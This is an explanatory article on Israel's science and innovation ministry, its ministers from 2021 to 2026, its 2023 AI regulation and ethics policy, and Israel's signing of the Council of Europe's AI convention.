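# Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology: its ministers and its AI policy

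## What is the ministry, and who has led its work on AI?

The Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, established in 1982, is the Israeli government department in charge of civilian science policy. In August 2021 the government gave it the job of leading national policy on artificial intelligence, and three ministers have since headed the ministry: Orit Farkash-HaCohen, Ofir Akunis and Gila Gamliel. In those years the ministry drew up a national AI plan and, with the Ministry of Justice, published Israel's first policy on AI regulation and ethics in December 2023. Israel signed the Council of Europe's AI convention in September 2024. Leadership of AI policy has since moved to a National AI Directorate in the Prime Minister's Office, which the government announced on 12 October 2025, according to J-Wire's *Israel launches new AI strategy* (2026).

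The ministry is small, and AI was never its main business. In *משרד המדע בתקופת גמליאל* ("The science ministry in Gamliel's time"), a critical review for the Israeli science site Hayadan, Avi Blizovsky (2026) describes tasks that no other ministry performs. The ministry oversees the Israel Space Agency, pays for regional research centers in the north and south, and runs scholarships, community science centers and science education programs. It should also lead civilian research in fields that the market does not fund. He reports that the ministry has struggled with these older duties too, with the space program's budget falling by about 77% within three years and the regional centers warning of unpaid salaries.

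Governments have renamed the ministry several times. It began as "Science and Development", was joined to culture and sport for some years, and added "Space" to its name in 2013. It gained "Innovation" between September 2020, when Yizhar Shai was still Minister of Science and Technology, and 1 August 2021, when a formal cabinet decision used the present name. The government that took office in June 2021 most likely made the change. Shai, a former technology investor, had already argued for it. Zerahiya (2020) reported in *All innovation should be brought under one government ministry* that Shai wanted the state to "unite all the agencies that deal with [innovation] under one ministry" and pointed to other countries that had a dedicated ministry of innovation.

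That unification has remained partial. The Innovation Authority, the public body that funds Israeli technology research and development, runs much of the state's spending on AI, but it grew out of the Economy Ministry, not the science ministry. Economy Minister Aryeh Deri and Finance Minister Moshe Kahlon proposed it, and the cabinet agreed in June 2015, according to the Ministry of Economy's *Government approves National Authority for Technology and Innovation* (2015). Under the older system, many companies had turned down state grants because the procedures were cumbersome and the terms rigid. The reform therefore let the authority's council set the terms of its grants, as the authority explains in *EU's main funding instrument for Research and Innovation*.

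The ministry has a seat on that council but does not control it. Six council members attended the meeting of 11 November 2025, according to the Israel Innovation Authority's minutes, *פרוטוקול ישיבת מועצת הרשות הלאומית לחדשנות טכנולוגית* (2026). They were Victor Israel Gosalker, a division head at the innovation ministry; two members from the Finance Ministry; two representatives of the public; and the authority's chairman, Alon Stoppel, who presided.

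### Resolutions 212 and 173

The ministry's powers over AI come from government resolutions, which are numbered cabinet decisions. These resolutions bind ministries, but they are not laws passed by the Knesset, Israel's parliament, so a later cabinet can change them without a parliamentary vote.

Resolution 212, of 1 August 2021, is the founding decision. The AI section of its official English translation, the Israeli government's *Government Resolution No. 212* (2023), has two parts, the first of which covers policy. The cabinet assigned the innovation minister to lead the government's work on AI regulation, data policy, ethics, civilian international cooperation and the use of AI in the civilian public sector. The minister would also represent Israel in civilian international forums and formulate a national plan, which had to take account of accepted legal and ethical principles, such as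 those that the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted in 2019.

The ministry's director general was to head a team for this work, with members from several ministries and agencies, including the Prime Minister's Office, the Defense Ministry, the Finance Ministry and the Innovation Authority. The team had 180 days, until the end of January 2022, to submit recommendations. After that, the minister had to give the cabinet a progress report once a year. The cabinet also specified that the Defense Ministry would keep all its powers and that the Innovation Authority and the universities would keep their independence.

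The minister had a broad mandate to set AI policy, but other bodies led most of the spending. The funds went through the Telem forum, a standing body in which the main public funders of research pool their budgets for national infrastructure. The cabinet approved a first phase of about 550 million new shekels (NIS) for 2021 to 2023 to pay for training researchers, a national supercomputing center, language technology for Hebrew and Arabic, and a regulatory environment in which the field could develop. Each part would have its own lead body from among the Telem members, and the ministry got the regulatory part.

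Expert committees had asked for far more money, according to *Israel's New AI Policy* by the Israel Tech Policy Institute, an independent research group. A large expert initiative led from Tel Aviv University recommended NIS 10 billion over five years and a dedicated administration in the Prime Minister's Office. A committee of the Telem forum recommended NIS 5.26 billion, about ten times the amount for the first phase.

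Resolution 173 followed on 24 February 2023, under a new government. The Israeli government's *Government Resolution No. 173* (2023) presents it as a continuation of Resolution 212. According to the institute's summary, the cabinet adopted a national AI program with three lines of work: faster basic and applied research, shared assets and pilot ventures for industry, and AI applications in the civilian public sector. It also told the ministry to set up a government knowledge and coordination center for AI, which the ministry proposed in more detail later that year as the AI Policy Coordination Center.

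The Finance Ministry could authorize commitments of up to NIS 500 million, about $134 million, for 2023 to 2026. A Knesset research summary gives the same limit. Such an authorization permits signing contracts up to that sum, but it does not mean the money has been spent. When the institute checked the Prime Minister's Office's own tracking of Resolution 212, more than two years after the cabinet passed it, the entry still showed the budget as unallocated.

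Several bodies share the funds. The Israel Innovation Authority's *National Program for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists five members of the Telem forum as of April 2025: the innovation ministry, the Finance Ministry, the Defense Ministry's research directorate, the committee that plans and budgets higher education, and the Innovation Authority itself. The National Digital Agency, which modernizes government services, and the foreign and justice ministries also took part in the program. The authority put the budget to that point at about NIS 1 billion for 2021 to 2026. The two ceilings, NIS 550 million and NIS 500 million, add up to nearly the same amount, so the figure probably describes what the cabinet had authorized rather than what the bodies had paid out.

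### Three ministers

Farkash-HaCohen, of the centrist Blue and White party, took office on 13 June 2021, seven weeks before Resolution 212. She made AI a priority from the start, and her director general, Hila Hadad Hamelnik, said the minister had defined it as the main task. Hadad Hamelnik led the team that wrote the plan. The team drew on two earlier expert committees, one under Orna Berry and the other under Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, and had help from the consultancy KPMG.

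The minister presented the main points of the national program at a conference in Tel Aviv on 18 July 2022, almost a year after the resolution. Hayadan carried the announcement. It put the plan at about NIS 2 billion, nearly four times what the cabinet had approved for the first phase. The aims included:

- doubling the number of researchers in academia and building a supercomputer
- opening government data to developers as "information assets"
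- running AI projects inside ministries, with a pool of experts to help them
- adopting ethical principles and writing an AI guide for regulators

The ministry did not publish the full plan that day, as the Israel Tech Policy Institute noted. The Innovation Authority's *Public call governmental AI projects* (2023) dates the plan's publication to January 2023, after Farkash-HaCohen had left.

In her speech at the launch, she called AI critical to the standing of Israeli high-tech, but said that the country was behind in the global race and scored poorly in some international indices, partly because of its national strategy and government spending. She wanted rules that would enable the technology and match what other countries were doing, along with tools for managing its risks. She also announced that Israel had joined the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental forum.

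The officials at the conference came from both sides of the arrangement that Resolution 212 had created. Tom Dan, a deputy director general, represented the ministry, and Dror Bin, the Innovation Authority's chief executive, represented the main funder. Ziv Katzir, who ran the AI infrastructure program, also attended. He stayed in his job after both the minister and her successor had left theirs.

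In October 2022, Farkash-HaCohen asked the public to comment on the recommendations in a draft document on AI policy, regulation and ethics, which the Justice Ministry had prepared. The draft concluded that no special AI law was needed at that stage, but that the question should be revisited as the field developed. Farkash-HaCohen's term ended on 29 December 2022, when the new government took office, and the draft passed to her successor.

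Akunis, of Benjamin Netanyahu's right-wing Likud party, first ran the ministry from August 2015 to May 2020 and began his second term on 29 December 2022. The cabinet passed Resolution 173 within two months. Three days after that, he presented his goals to the Knesset's science committee with his director general, Gadi Arieli, and the ministry's chief scientist, Avi Domb. The minutes of that session, *פרוטוקול מס' 6 מישיבת ועדת המדע והטכנולוגיה* (2023), list them among the participants.

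Akunis's public remarks on AI focused on government services. In August 2023 the ministry and the National Digital Agency invited public-sector managers to propose AI projects that would improve service to citizens or make their offices more efficient. He promised "a significant leap forward in public service", as reported in Hayadan's *For the first time in Israel, implementing artificial intelligence*. This focus was narrower than his predecessor's concern about Israel's place in the global race, but it took up one part of her plan.

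Akunis's most lasting act as minister came on 17 December 2023, when he announced that he was adopting the final policy on AI regulation and ethics. The ministry had written it with the Ministry of Justice, and like the draft, it favoured flexible guidance over a general AI law. Akunis also said he would bring the policy to the cabinet for a formal decision, but the cabinet had not made one when the Israel Tech Policy Institute wrote its review soon afterwards. The cabinet had, however, decided on 22 December that the ministry could appoint a senior head for an AI division without the usual civil-service tender. The institute thought this showed the post's seniority and could also allow the appointment to become political.

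Akunis left three months later to become consul general in New York. In his parting remarks, he listed achievements in robotics, scholarships, emergency grants to start-ups after the war broke out, a tax law for investors and a bigger budget for the Innovation Authority. The achievements quoted in Hayadan's *Gila Gamliel replaces Ofir Akunis as Minister of Science* (2024) do not include the 2023 AI Policy.

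Gamliel, also of Likud, came from the Intelligence Ministry. The cabinet approved her move on 17 March 2024 and transferred that ministry's responsibilities to the Prime Minister's Office, according to *Israel's Ministry of Science under new leadership* (2024) by COGERIL, a German site that follows Israeli research. She took office the next day. At the handover ceremony on 19 March, she named three goals: to put Israel at the forefront of AI research and development, to bring start-ups and the security forces closer together, and to provide equal access to science. She also said the country had to define responsible development and use of AI and protect basic rights.

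She inherited a program whose August 2023 call for projects had produced few visible results, according to COGERIL's *Israel aspires to lead in Artificial Intelligence*, which drew on *The Jerusalem Post*. It also cited a Startup Snapshot survey in which 42% of AI investors thought Israel had a competitive edge. Startup Snapshot attributed this result to limited access to large datasets, competition from the United States and China, and a shortage of skilled people. An investor survey measures reputation more than government performance, but the national program was supposed to ease two of those three problems.

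The program's second phase began on 17 September 2024. The Israel Innovation Authority (2024) announced NIS 500 million for work until 2027. This was evidently the money that Resolution 173 had authorized nineteen months earlier, with a later end date. The plans included a national AI research institute, an army training program for hundreds of AI specialists, incentives for foreign experts, and competitions for AI projects in ministries and local authorities. Work on regulation and ethics would continue from the first phase.

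In her statement at the launch, Gamliel emphasized local government, where she hoped AI would narrow social gaps. She promised to do all this "responsibly, in line with the international agreements we have signed", a few days after Israel had signed the Council of Europe's convention. Nine officials gave statements, and she was the only one from the innovation ministry. The rest came from the Finance Ministry, the Defense Ministry, the Innovation Authority, the higher education council, the National Digital Agency and the program itself, which Katzir now directed. A scientific committee led by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham advised the program.

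The State Comptroller's critical audit of November 2024 and the creation of the National AI Directorate both came during Gamliel's term. She nevertheless continued to present AI as part of her ministry's field. In September 2026 she led the ministry's annual conference for foreign diplomats, with about 120 ambassadors and science attachés from some 60 missions. Yehuda Konfortes (2026) reported in *משרד המדע הציג לשגרירים ונספחים מדעיים את מפת החדשנות של ישראל* that AI was one of four leading topics, alongside quantum technology, scientific research and space.

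### The change of government in December 2026

Israel held a general election on 27 October 2026. Netanyahu's Likud remained the largest party, with 27 of the Knesset's 120 seats, but his bloc won 53, short of a majority. The centrist party Yashar, led by the former army chief Gadi Eisenkot, came second with 21, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026). Netanyahu had reportedly planned a separate post of AI minister and promised it to the entrepreneur Oren Dobronsky during the campaign, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Benjamin Netanyahu promises high-tech entrepreneur Dobronsky AI minister role*.

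On 6 December 2026 Eisenkot told President Isaac Herzog that he had formed a government. It still needed the Knesset's approval, according to CBS News' *Israeli opposition leader Gadi Eisenkot tells president* (2026), and that morning *The Jerusalem Post* had counted only 47 seats in his coalition. The outgoing government stays in place until the Knesset approves a new one, so Gamliel still held the ministry that day.

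Her successor was not yet known. Two detailed cabinet lists published on 1 December, in The Yeshiva World's *Eizenkot Government Takes Shape* (2026) and i24NEWS's *Eisenkot seals 'Change Bloc' coalition pacts as emerging cabinet lineup takes shape* (2026), included no minister for innovation and science. Eisenkot was also planning to reduce the number of ministries, but this one was not among the four that The Yeshiva World listed as candidates for closure.

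Farkash-HaCohen may return to the cabinet, though perhaps not to her old post. She ran third on Yashar's list, according to IsraelValley's *Le parti centriste Yashar de Gadi Eisenkot* (2026), and The Yeshiva World listed her for the Energy Ministry. But a day later, Moran Azoulay's *ראש בראש על תיק החינוך* ("Head to head over the education portfolio", 2026) described her and other senior Yashar members as still competing for the small and medium-sized ministries that Eisenkot had not given to his partners.

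## What does the 2023 AI Policy say?

The 2023 AI Policy gives Israeli regulators guidelines for dealing with AI in the private sector. It recommends letting each regulator judge whether its own field needs new rules, instead of passing a general AI law. Under the policy, regulators should prefer non-binding tools where possible. The full text is in Hebrew. *Responsible Innovation* (2023), the official English summary from Israel's Ministry of Innovation, Science and Technology, focuses on the recommendations.

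The policy does not cover the government's own use of AI. The drafters thought some parts could apply to the public sector, but they left that to a separate policy still in preparation. The guidelines therefore cover a bank that scores loan applicants, but not a ministry that uses AI to decide who receives a benefit. They apply to the whole life of an AI system but focus mainly on its use and deployment.

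The 2023 AI Policy calls its approach "responsible innovation" and treats innovation as complementary to ethics and regulation. It aims to encourage AI, remove regulatory barriers and give companies more legal certainty, while minimizing violations of basic rights. In her cover letter to the draft, *מדיניות רגולציה ואתיקה בתחום הבינה המלאכותית בישראל* ("Regulation and ethics policy on artificial intelligence in Israel", 2022), Farkash-HaCohen described the same idea as a balance between protecting the individual and promoting the technology. Her description also fits the final text, which weighs most protections against the burdens they would impose.

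### Seven challenges

The 2023 AI Policy identifies seven problems that AI raises in the private sector. It calls them "challenges" so that regulators would consider the benefits of AI systems as well as the risks.

Discrimination can arise when a system learns from biased data or relies on a detail that stands in for something else, as a postal code can for ethnic origin or income. Because one system may make a very large number of decisions, it can entrench the bias. But a well-designed system can also reduce existing discrimination.

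Human oversight helps to catch errors, but AI systems are useful largely because they automate work, so the 2023 AI Policy does not require a person in every decision. The draft had also said that human involvement could be ineffective or even harmful. The policy leaves regulators to decide when a person should take part and how to divide responsibility between person and machine.

Explainability is the ability to show how a system works, or why it reached a particular decision, in terms people can understand. Many models are "black boxes" whose reasoning is hard to extract, so arbitrary or mistaken decisions may go unnoticed. However, broad duties to explain could be technically difficult and expensive to meet, and companies worry about exposing their intellectual property.

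Disclosure means telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, or that one is helping to decide their case. Some operators have reasons to hide their use of AI. The 2023 AI Policy links such concealment to disinformation and consumer manipulation, but leaves open how far a duty to disclose should reach.

Safety covers both technical faults and deliberate attacks on a system or its training data. Developers usually have their own reasons to prevent these, so the drafters saw a need for regulators to step in only in some cases, such as when the harm falls on outsiders and the developer has less incentive to prevent it.

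Accountability is difficult because liability law is based on the actions of people. If an autonomous system causes harm, courts and lawmakers have to decide who is responsible, and whether that person is liable only if negligent or regardless of fault. The 2023 AI Policy does not choose between these two standards, but recommends stronger internal controls in companies and solutions suited to each sector.

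Privacy law conflicts with the way developers train AI. Developers want large amounts of historical data, including personal information collected for another purpose, but privacy rules limit such reuse and require organizations to delete information they no longer need.

### What regulators should do

Existing law already deals with some of these problems. The drafters pointed to contract, tort, consumer protection and privacy law, and to the special rules for fields such as banking, insurance, medicine and vehicle safety. They saw a case for intervention where those laws fail to capture the effects of a new technology or lead to a socially undesirable result. Under the six regulatory principles, a regulator should:

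- judge whether its own sector has a concrete need for AI rules, and fit any new rules to the existing ones and to a uniform government policy
- keep its rules as close as possible to those of leading countries and international organizations
- assess the risk of each use, weigh it against the benefits and safeguards, and encourage companies to manage their own risks
- proceed in steps, with pilot projects and regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised trials of a product under relaxed or adapted rules
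- favour regulation that enables the technology, and consider "soft" tools such as ethical principles, voluntary standards and self-regulation
- consult industry, especially smaller businesses, as well as academics, civil society and the public

The 2023 AI Policy favors sectoral regulation but recommends that the government periodically reassess whether it needs horizontal legislation, meaning one law for AI in all fields, particularly for problems that several sectors share. Soft regulation is also only a preference, so regulators with the legal power to make binding rules can still do so.

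The risk principle resembles the European Union's AI Act, but the Act itself lists forbidden uses and sets out a category of high-risk uses. The Israeli policy leaves each regulator to decide which uses are risky and what to do about them.

### Ethical principles without legal force

The policy also contains six ethical principles adapted from those of the OECD, which Resolution 212 had named as an example. In 2022, the drafters explained that they chose the OECD principles because developed countries with different legal systems had agreed on them, so they offered a shared vocabulary, and because they were compatible with the rule of law and democratic values.

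The principles are that:

- AI should promote growth, sustainable development and Israeli leadership in innovation.
- Developers and users of AI should respect the rule of law, basic rights and public interests, especially human dignity and privacy.
- They should consider the risk of bias and discrimination, while remembering that AI can also promote equality.
- People should know when they are interacting with AI or when it is involved in a decision about them, and should receive an understandable explanation, "to the extent possible and in appropriate cases".
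- Suitable measures should reduce safety and cyber risks throughout a system's life.
- Developers, operators and users should answer for the proper working of their systems and for applying the other principles.

The OECD lists five principles. The Israeli policy has six because it makes equality a separate principle, and it adds Israeli leadership in innovation to the principle on growth. The Israel Tech Policy Institute said that some of the six, such as the one on growth, are closer to goals than to ethical principles.

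The principles do not bind regulators or companies. They are meant as points to consider when people build AI, use it or write rules for it. The AI Policy also says they should not "constitute a tool for legal interpretation", so that courts do not, for example, read the principles' recommendations into a vague legal standard such as reasonable care.

### The proposed AI Policy Coordination Center

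If every regulator makes its own decisions, their rules may overlap or contradict each other. To prevent this, the drafters proposed the AI Policy Coordination Center, a body of civil servants with expertise in policy, law and technology. The ministry would set it up with the Justice Ministry's economic law department. It would have seven tasks:

- advising regulators on whether they need AI rules and how to write them
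- coordinating between agencies
- leading work that cuts across sectors, and updating the policy
- advising the government and monitoring how it carries out the policy
- leading Israel's representation in international forums on AI rules and standards
- publishing information and tools for regulators and companies
- setting up forums for consultation with people outside government

A senior ministry official would chair the Center's steering committee. The other members would come from the justice and finance ministries, the Regulatory Authority, the Privacy Protection Authority, the National Digital Agency and the Innovation Authority. The committee would also recommend a national AI strategy to the minister, according to Hayadan's *Israel adopts international principles for innovation and responsible use of artificial intelligence*.

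The Center would have influence but little power. *Proactive caution*, an analysis from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the Center's tasks as broad, but none of them involves making decisions. Existing regulators would keep any enforcement powers they already had.

The policy also recommends that regulators, with the Center's help, immediately map how the companies they supervise use AI and what risks follow. The government should create one forum for regulators and experts, and another for industry, academics and civil society. The policy also recommends that the ministry take an active part in international work on AI rules. The Center should lead the development of a common risk-management tool so that companies and regulators can describe risks in the same terms.

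### An example: a rejected loan application

AI credit scoring is a useful test of the policy because it raises nearly all of the seven challenges. The practice was already spreading in Israel when the ministry published the draft. In the law review article *חיתום אשראי צרכני על סמך עיבוד מידע אלגוריתמי* ("Consumer credit underwriting based on algorithmic data processing", 2022), Ruth Plato-Shinar and Maayan Perel described how more and more lenders used AI to weigh a vast range of financial and non-financial data. They credited these tools with accuracy and efficiency, but saw a real risk of discrimination and of harm to disadvantaged groups.

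Under the policy, the financial regulators would decide whether new rules are needed for cases where such a system rejects an applicant. For a bank, the regulator is the Banking Supervision Department of the Bank of Israel, the country's central bank. The Center could advise the department but not overrule it.

The financial regulators had begun to study the question before the policy came out. In March 2023, the Israeli Ministry of Justice's *A new inter-ministerial team is exploring the use of artificial intelligence* announced a joint team with members from the finance and justice ministries, the financial regulators and the Competition Authority. Its task included advising on whether AI in finance needed regulation.

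Under the ethical principles, the lender should check its system for bias, including bias that enters through details such as an address. It should tell applicants that AI helps make the decision and, in appropriate cases, explain a rejection in terms they can understand. It should also protect their data, keep the system reliable and accept responsibility for the results. But the lender could cite technical limits or its intellectual property as a reason to explain less.

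The lender has other duties that are binding, under existing privacy, consumer protection, contract and tort law and the prohibitions on discrimination. The financial team stressed in its final report, published in December 2025, that using AI does not change a lender's existing legal obligations, according to the law firm Barnea Jaffa Lande's *AI Use in the Financial Sector*. The team also proposed letting financial firms train AI on personal data they had already collected, without asking for consent again. Barnea Jaffa Lande noted that this conflicts with the current Privacy Protection Law and might require the Knesset to amend it.

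Banks must also follow a directive from their supervisor, the Bank of Israel. *Management of Model Risk*, issued in August 2024, covers the models that banks use to grant credit and has an appendix on AI models. In its circular introducing the directive, the Bank of Israel warned that AI models could create new risks for banks or amplify existing ones. The 2023 policy allows sectoral regulators to make binding rules like these without a general AI law.

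The rejected applicant could sue if the lender had broken an existing law, for example by discriminating unlawfully or misusing personal data. Ignoring an ethical principle would not be grounds for a lawsuit, and the applicant could not ask a court to interpret the law in light of those principles. The Center could not order the lender to reconsider. Someone who suspects discrimination may need an explanation to prove it, but the policy creates no right to one.

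The financial team later addressed part of this problem. In their joint announcement of the final report, the regulators said that financial firms should have to explain how their systems work, but not necessarily every individual decision. According to Barnea Jaffa Lande, the team recommended a specific explanation when AI plays a material part in a decision, and wanted lenders to be able to explain credit decisions clearly. Applicants could not rely on these recommendations until a regulator made them binding.

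### From the 2022 draft to the final text

The draft came out in Hebrew on 30 October 2022. Farkash-HaCohen signed it with that date, and Israeli experts who commented on it used the same one. In its English summary of the final policy, the ministry dates the draft to 17 November 2022 and cites a page in the English section of the government's website whose address contains that date. The later date is most likely that of the English announcement.

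Sources give three different dates for the final policy. IAPP reports that Akunis endorsed it on 13 December 2023. The ministry announced and published it on 17 December, according to DataGuidance's *Israel*, a legal news bulletin. Another DataGuidance bulletin gives 18 December, as does AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents that holds a copy of the ministry's text. The best publication date is 17 December. The minister probably approved the policy on 13 December, and the 18 December date is probably due to a day's delay in recording the publication.

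The main ideas did not change between the draft and the final policy. The draft contained the same six regulatory and six ethical principles, and likewise gave the ethical ones no legal status. The law firm AYR's client note *A final version has been published of the Israeli Government's document* (2023), issued three days after the final policy was published, described it as adopting the draft's principles with "concrete and important additions".

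The minister's 2022 draft proposed a "knowledge and coordination center" with a shorter list of tasks than the final text gives it. The final text adds responsibility for leading Israel's international representation on AI rules, and it describes the steering committee and its members. It also recommends periodic reviews on legislation, a question the draft had only left open.

The transparency principle became more specific. In the draft, developers and users only had to consider the need to inform people and explain decisions. The final version distinguishes among knowing that one is interacting with AI, knowing that AI is involved in a decision, and receiving an explanation. But it also names intellectual property as a factor that can limit what people receive.

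The final text also mentions foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that developers can adapt to many tasks, and frontier AI, the most capable systems. OpenAI released ChatGPT a month after the draft appeared, so the drafters had a year to respond to the new interest in such models. They wrote only that the policy "contemplates future work" on the models' implications. The English summary sets no special duties for the companies that develop them. This is a significant gap in a sectoral policy, because a bank, a hospital and a school may all use the same model, and none of their regulators is responsible for the model as a whole.

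### The argument over sectoral and soft regulation

Meir Levin, the deputy attorney general for economic law, wanted Israel to regulate AI gradually and in line with other countries. According to Hayadan, he warned that barriers could keep innovative products from the Israeli public or restrict local industry. The government also cited trade. High-tech companies produce 18% of Israel's GDP and half of its exports, according to IAPP, so many of them must follow foreign rules anyway. A rigid Israeli law might soon diverge from those rules and add to the companies' burden.

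Even critics of sectoral regulation accept that it has advantages. A banking supervisor, for example, understands credit models better than a general AI authority would and can write more precise rules for them.

The most detailed Israeli criticism of the draft came in December 2022, in the Israel Democracy Institute's *חוות דעת למשרד המדע בנושא בינה מלאכותית* ("Opinion for the science ministry on artificial intelligence"). In it, Tehilla Shwartz Altshuler, Amir Cahane, Gadi Perl and Uri Freiman welcomed the ministry's work but argued that voluntary principles depend on the goodwill of companies. Companies have commercial reasons to make reliable products, but not always to treat customers equally. Their example was a credit-scoring company whose "black box" hides discrimination on forbidden grounds. They also cited facial recognition, where Microsoft, Amazon and IBM limited their sales to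 police while Clearview AI continued to sell its product.

They also argued that soft regulation weakens some of the policy's own tools. A sandbox attracts companies by offering relief from binding rules, so it offers little where few such rules exist. They also said that without legislation, Israel could not properly debate "red lines", the uses of AI that the state should prohibit outright. They wanted at least the prohibitions that the EU was then proposing, including one on social scoring.

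They were also concerned that Israel could become a "backyard" for products that other countries forbid. They cited the binary options industry, which sold risky financial bets from Israel to people abroad until the Knesset banned it, and research linking new European privacy rules to a shift of clinical trials toward countries with weaker data protection. Neither case involves AI, but the first shows that Israeli companies have used a gap in local law to sell abroad.

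The institute's experts wanted to combine sectoral rules with a law covering all sectors, because rules made by separate regulators could conflict, miss some uses of AI and leave regulators who have little technical knowledge to manage alone. They also wanted the Justice Ministry to lead the legislation, because the innovation ministry exists to promote industry. The final policy uses the Center to address the concern about conflicting rules, but it contains no red lines and leaves the ethical principles voluntary.

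Writing separately about the draft, Cahane agreed that it was too early for an Israeli AI act, but he objected that the drafters had not used sandboxes and international work to prepare for one. The EU had published its own proposal before Israel commissioned the document. Both sides accepted a period of soft regulation, but the critics wanted it to lead to a law, while the government committed only to reviewing whether it needs one.

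After the final version appeared, criticism turned to whether regulators could make the approach work. IAPP's analysis questioned whether most of them, except perhaps the Privacy Protection Authority, had the skills to write AI guidance for their fields. It added that some might avoid enforcing such guidance without explicit legal authority. It concluded that contracts with foreign customers would probably do more than the policy to make Israeli companies use AI responsibly.

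The Israel Tech Policy Institute attributed the choice of soft regulation partly to Israel's slow legislative process. The government had been working on a series of narrow amendments to the privacy law since 2011. The institute thought a flexible framework could work for a fast-moving technology if the government funded the Center and helped regulators learn. In the longer term, it wanted Israel to move toward legislation, as other leading economies were doing.

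## What did Israel take on by signing the Council of Europe's AI convention?

Israel has taken on very little so far. It signed the Convention on 5 September 2024, but as of 23 October 2026 it had not ratified it and the Convention was not in force. If Israel ratifies, it will accept binding duties on how its public bodies use AI, which the 2023 AI Policy did not cover. It would have much more freedom in how it deals with private companies, and the duties would not apply to its military.

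### How Israel came to sign

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 European states, separate from the European Union. Israel is not a member, but countries outside Europe often join the Council's treaties. Its cybercrime convention has 72 parties, many of them non-members, according to the Hebrew University's Federmann Cyber Security Center in *The Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

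The Council of Europe opened the talks on its AI treaty to interested states that shared its values. Israel was one of eleven non-members that took part as observers, along with the United States, Canada and Japan, according to the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) published with the text. The talks began in September 2022, as the legal journal eucrim noted in *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, and the organization adopted the text on 17 May 2024. Israel's 2023 AI Policy, which called for an active role abroad, came out during the talks.

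Israel sent officials from the science, justice and foreign ministries, the Innovation Authority and the National Digital Agency to the talks on the Convention, according to *Israel Signs International Treaty on AI and Human Rights* by the lawyers Ravia and Hammer (2024). Taking part allowed Israel to sign as soon as the Convention opened. Countries outside the Council of Europe that did not take part must wait until the Convention is in force and then need an invitation approved unanimously by the parties.

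Israel signed the convention at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius. Digital Policy Alert's *Israel signed Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* attributes the signature to the innovation ministry, but neither it nor the Council of Europe's announcement names the official who signed.

Gamliel said the Convention "places Israel as a full partner in the creation of international policy", Wrobel reported in *Israel signs global treaty to address risks of artificial intelligence* for *The Times of Israel*. She also presented the signature as a commitment to responsible innovation and human rights. Deputy Attorney General Gilad Noam said Israel had to stay involved in international processes despite the war, and that it wanted to show its allies it shared their aims.

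Wrobel's article also says that 57 countries signed, a mistake several other outlets made. The Council of Europe listed ten signatories that day: Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Israel, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. The number 57 comes from the negotiations, in which the 46 member states and 11 non-members took part alongside the EU. Digital Camera World's *57 nations sign first legally-binding AI agreement* (2024) has the wrong number in its headline, but the article correctly describes discussions between 57 countries.

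### Duties for public bodies

The Convention covers AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Its strongest duties apply to public authorities, including local ones, and to private companies acting on their behalf. A ministry that uses AI to decide who receives a benefit would be covered, as would a contractor that ran the system for it.

The Convention (Council of Europe, 2024) contains seven principles: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. Most resemble the voluntary ethical principles in Israel's policy, but a state that joins the Convention must have measures in place to carry out most of the treaty's principles. The safe innovation principle is weaker and only calls on states to enable supervised testing where appropriate.

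The convention's rules on remedies go further than the Israeli policy. They apply to AI systems that can significantly affect human rights. The state must have the relevant information about these systems documented and, where appropriate, given to the people affected. Those people must have enough information to contest a decision that the system made or substantially influenced, and an effective way to complain to an authority. A notice telling someone only that "the system" had rejected their benefit claim would probably not be enough.

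The Convention requires procedural safeguards where AI significantly affects people's rights, but leaves each state to judge which effects are "significant". The explanatory report gives human review, before or after the decision, as an example of a safeguard. States should also seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine, such as a chatbot on a government website. The Federmann Center was surprised that the Convention contains no explicit right to a human decision-maker, which the EU's data protection law provides.

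States must also have a process for finding and reducing risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout a system's life. This includes monitoring, keeping records and, where appropriate, testing a system before its first use. Each state must consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that it regards as incompatible with human rights. The Israel Democracy Institute's experts had wanted such "red lines" in the Israeli policy, but the Convention would not require Israel to adopt any.

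To check compliance, each party must have at least one independent oversight body with enough powers, expertise and resources. Each party must also report to the other parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. The convention sets no fines for violations, and Wrobel wrote that this raises questions about enforcement. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

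### A choice over private companies

One of the most disputed questions in the talks was how far the Convention should cover private companies. Many participants argued that a treaty that placed no duties on companies would miss the main developers of AI. The compromise requires states to address the risks from private AI but lets them choose how. Each state must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and can change it later.

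Countries and the EU have room to choose how they apply the Convention to private companies, as three declarations in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* show. Norway will apply the Convention's principles and duties to private companies in full. The EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which it did not specify.

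Israel had made no declaration by 23 October 2026, so it would have to choose an option when it ratifies. Ukraine's option would best suit the 2023 AI Policy. According to the explanatory report, voluntary and administrative measures can be enough, although the drafters expected states that chose this route to develop their approach over time.

Under the Norwegian option, Israel would have to make sure that the rejected loan applicant could get enough information to contest the decision, at least if the system significantly affected human rights. Under the Ukrainian option, the government could point to existing law, the Bank of Israel's directive on model risk and guidance for lenders, so the applicant might gain nothing new.

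### The dispute over security and defense

Three kinds of activity fall partly or wholly outside the Convention:

- **National defense** is excluded entirely. The drafters took the wording from the Council of Europe's own statute, which keeps defense out of the organization's work.
- **National security** is optional. A state need not apply the Convention to AI activities that protect its security interests, but those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions.
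- **Research and development** is excluded until a system becomes available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

Critics said the first two exclusions left Israel's most harmful uses of AI outside the convention. TRT World's *Licence to abuse?* (2024), a sharply anti-Israeli article from Turkey's public broadcaster, gives as one example Lavender, a system that produced a list of 37,000 targets in Gaza, according to an investigation by *+972 Magazine* and *Local Call*. The Israeli army has denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence. The article also cites Amnesty International's research on Red Wolf, a facial recognition system that scans Palestinians at checkpoints in Hebron.

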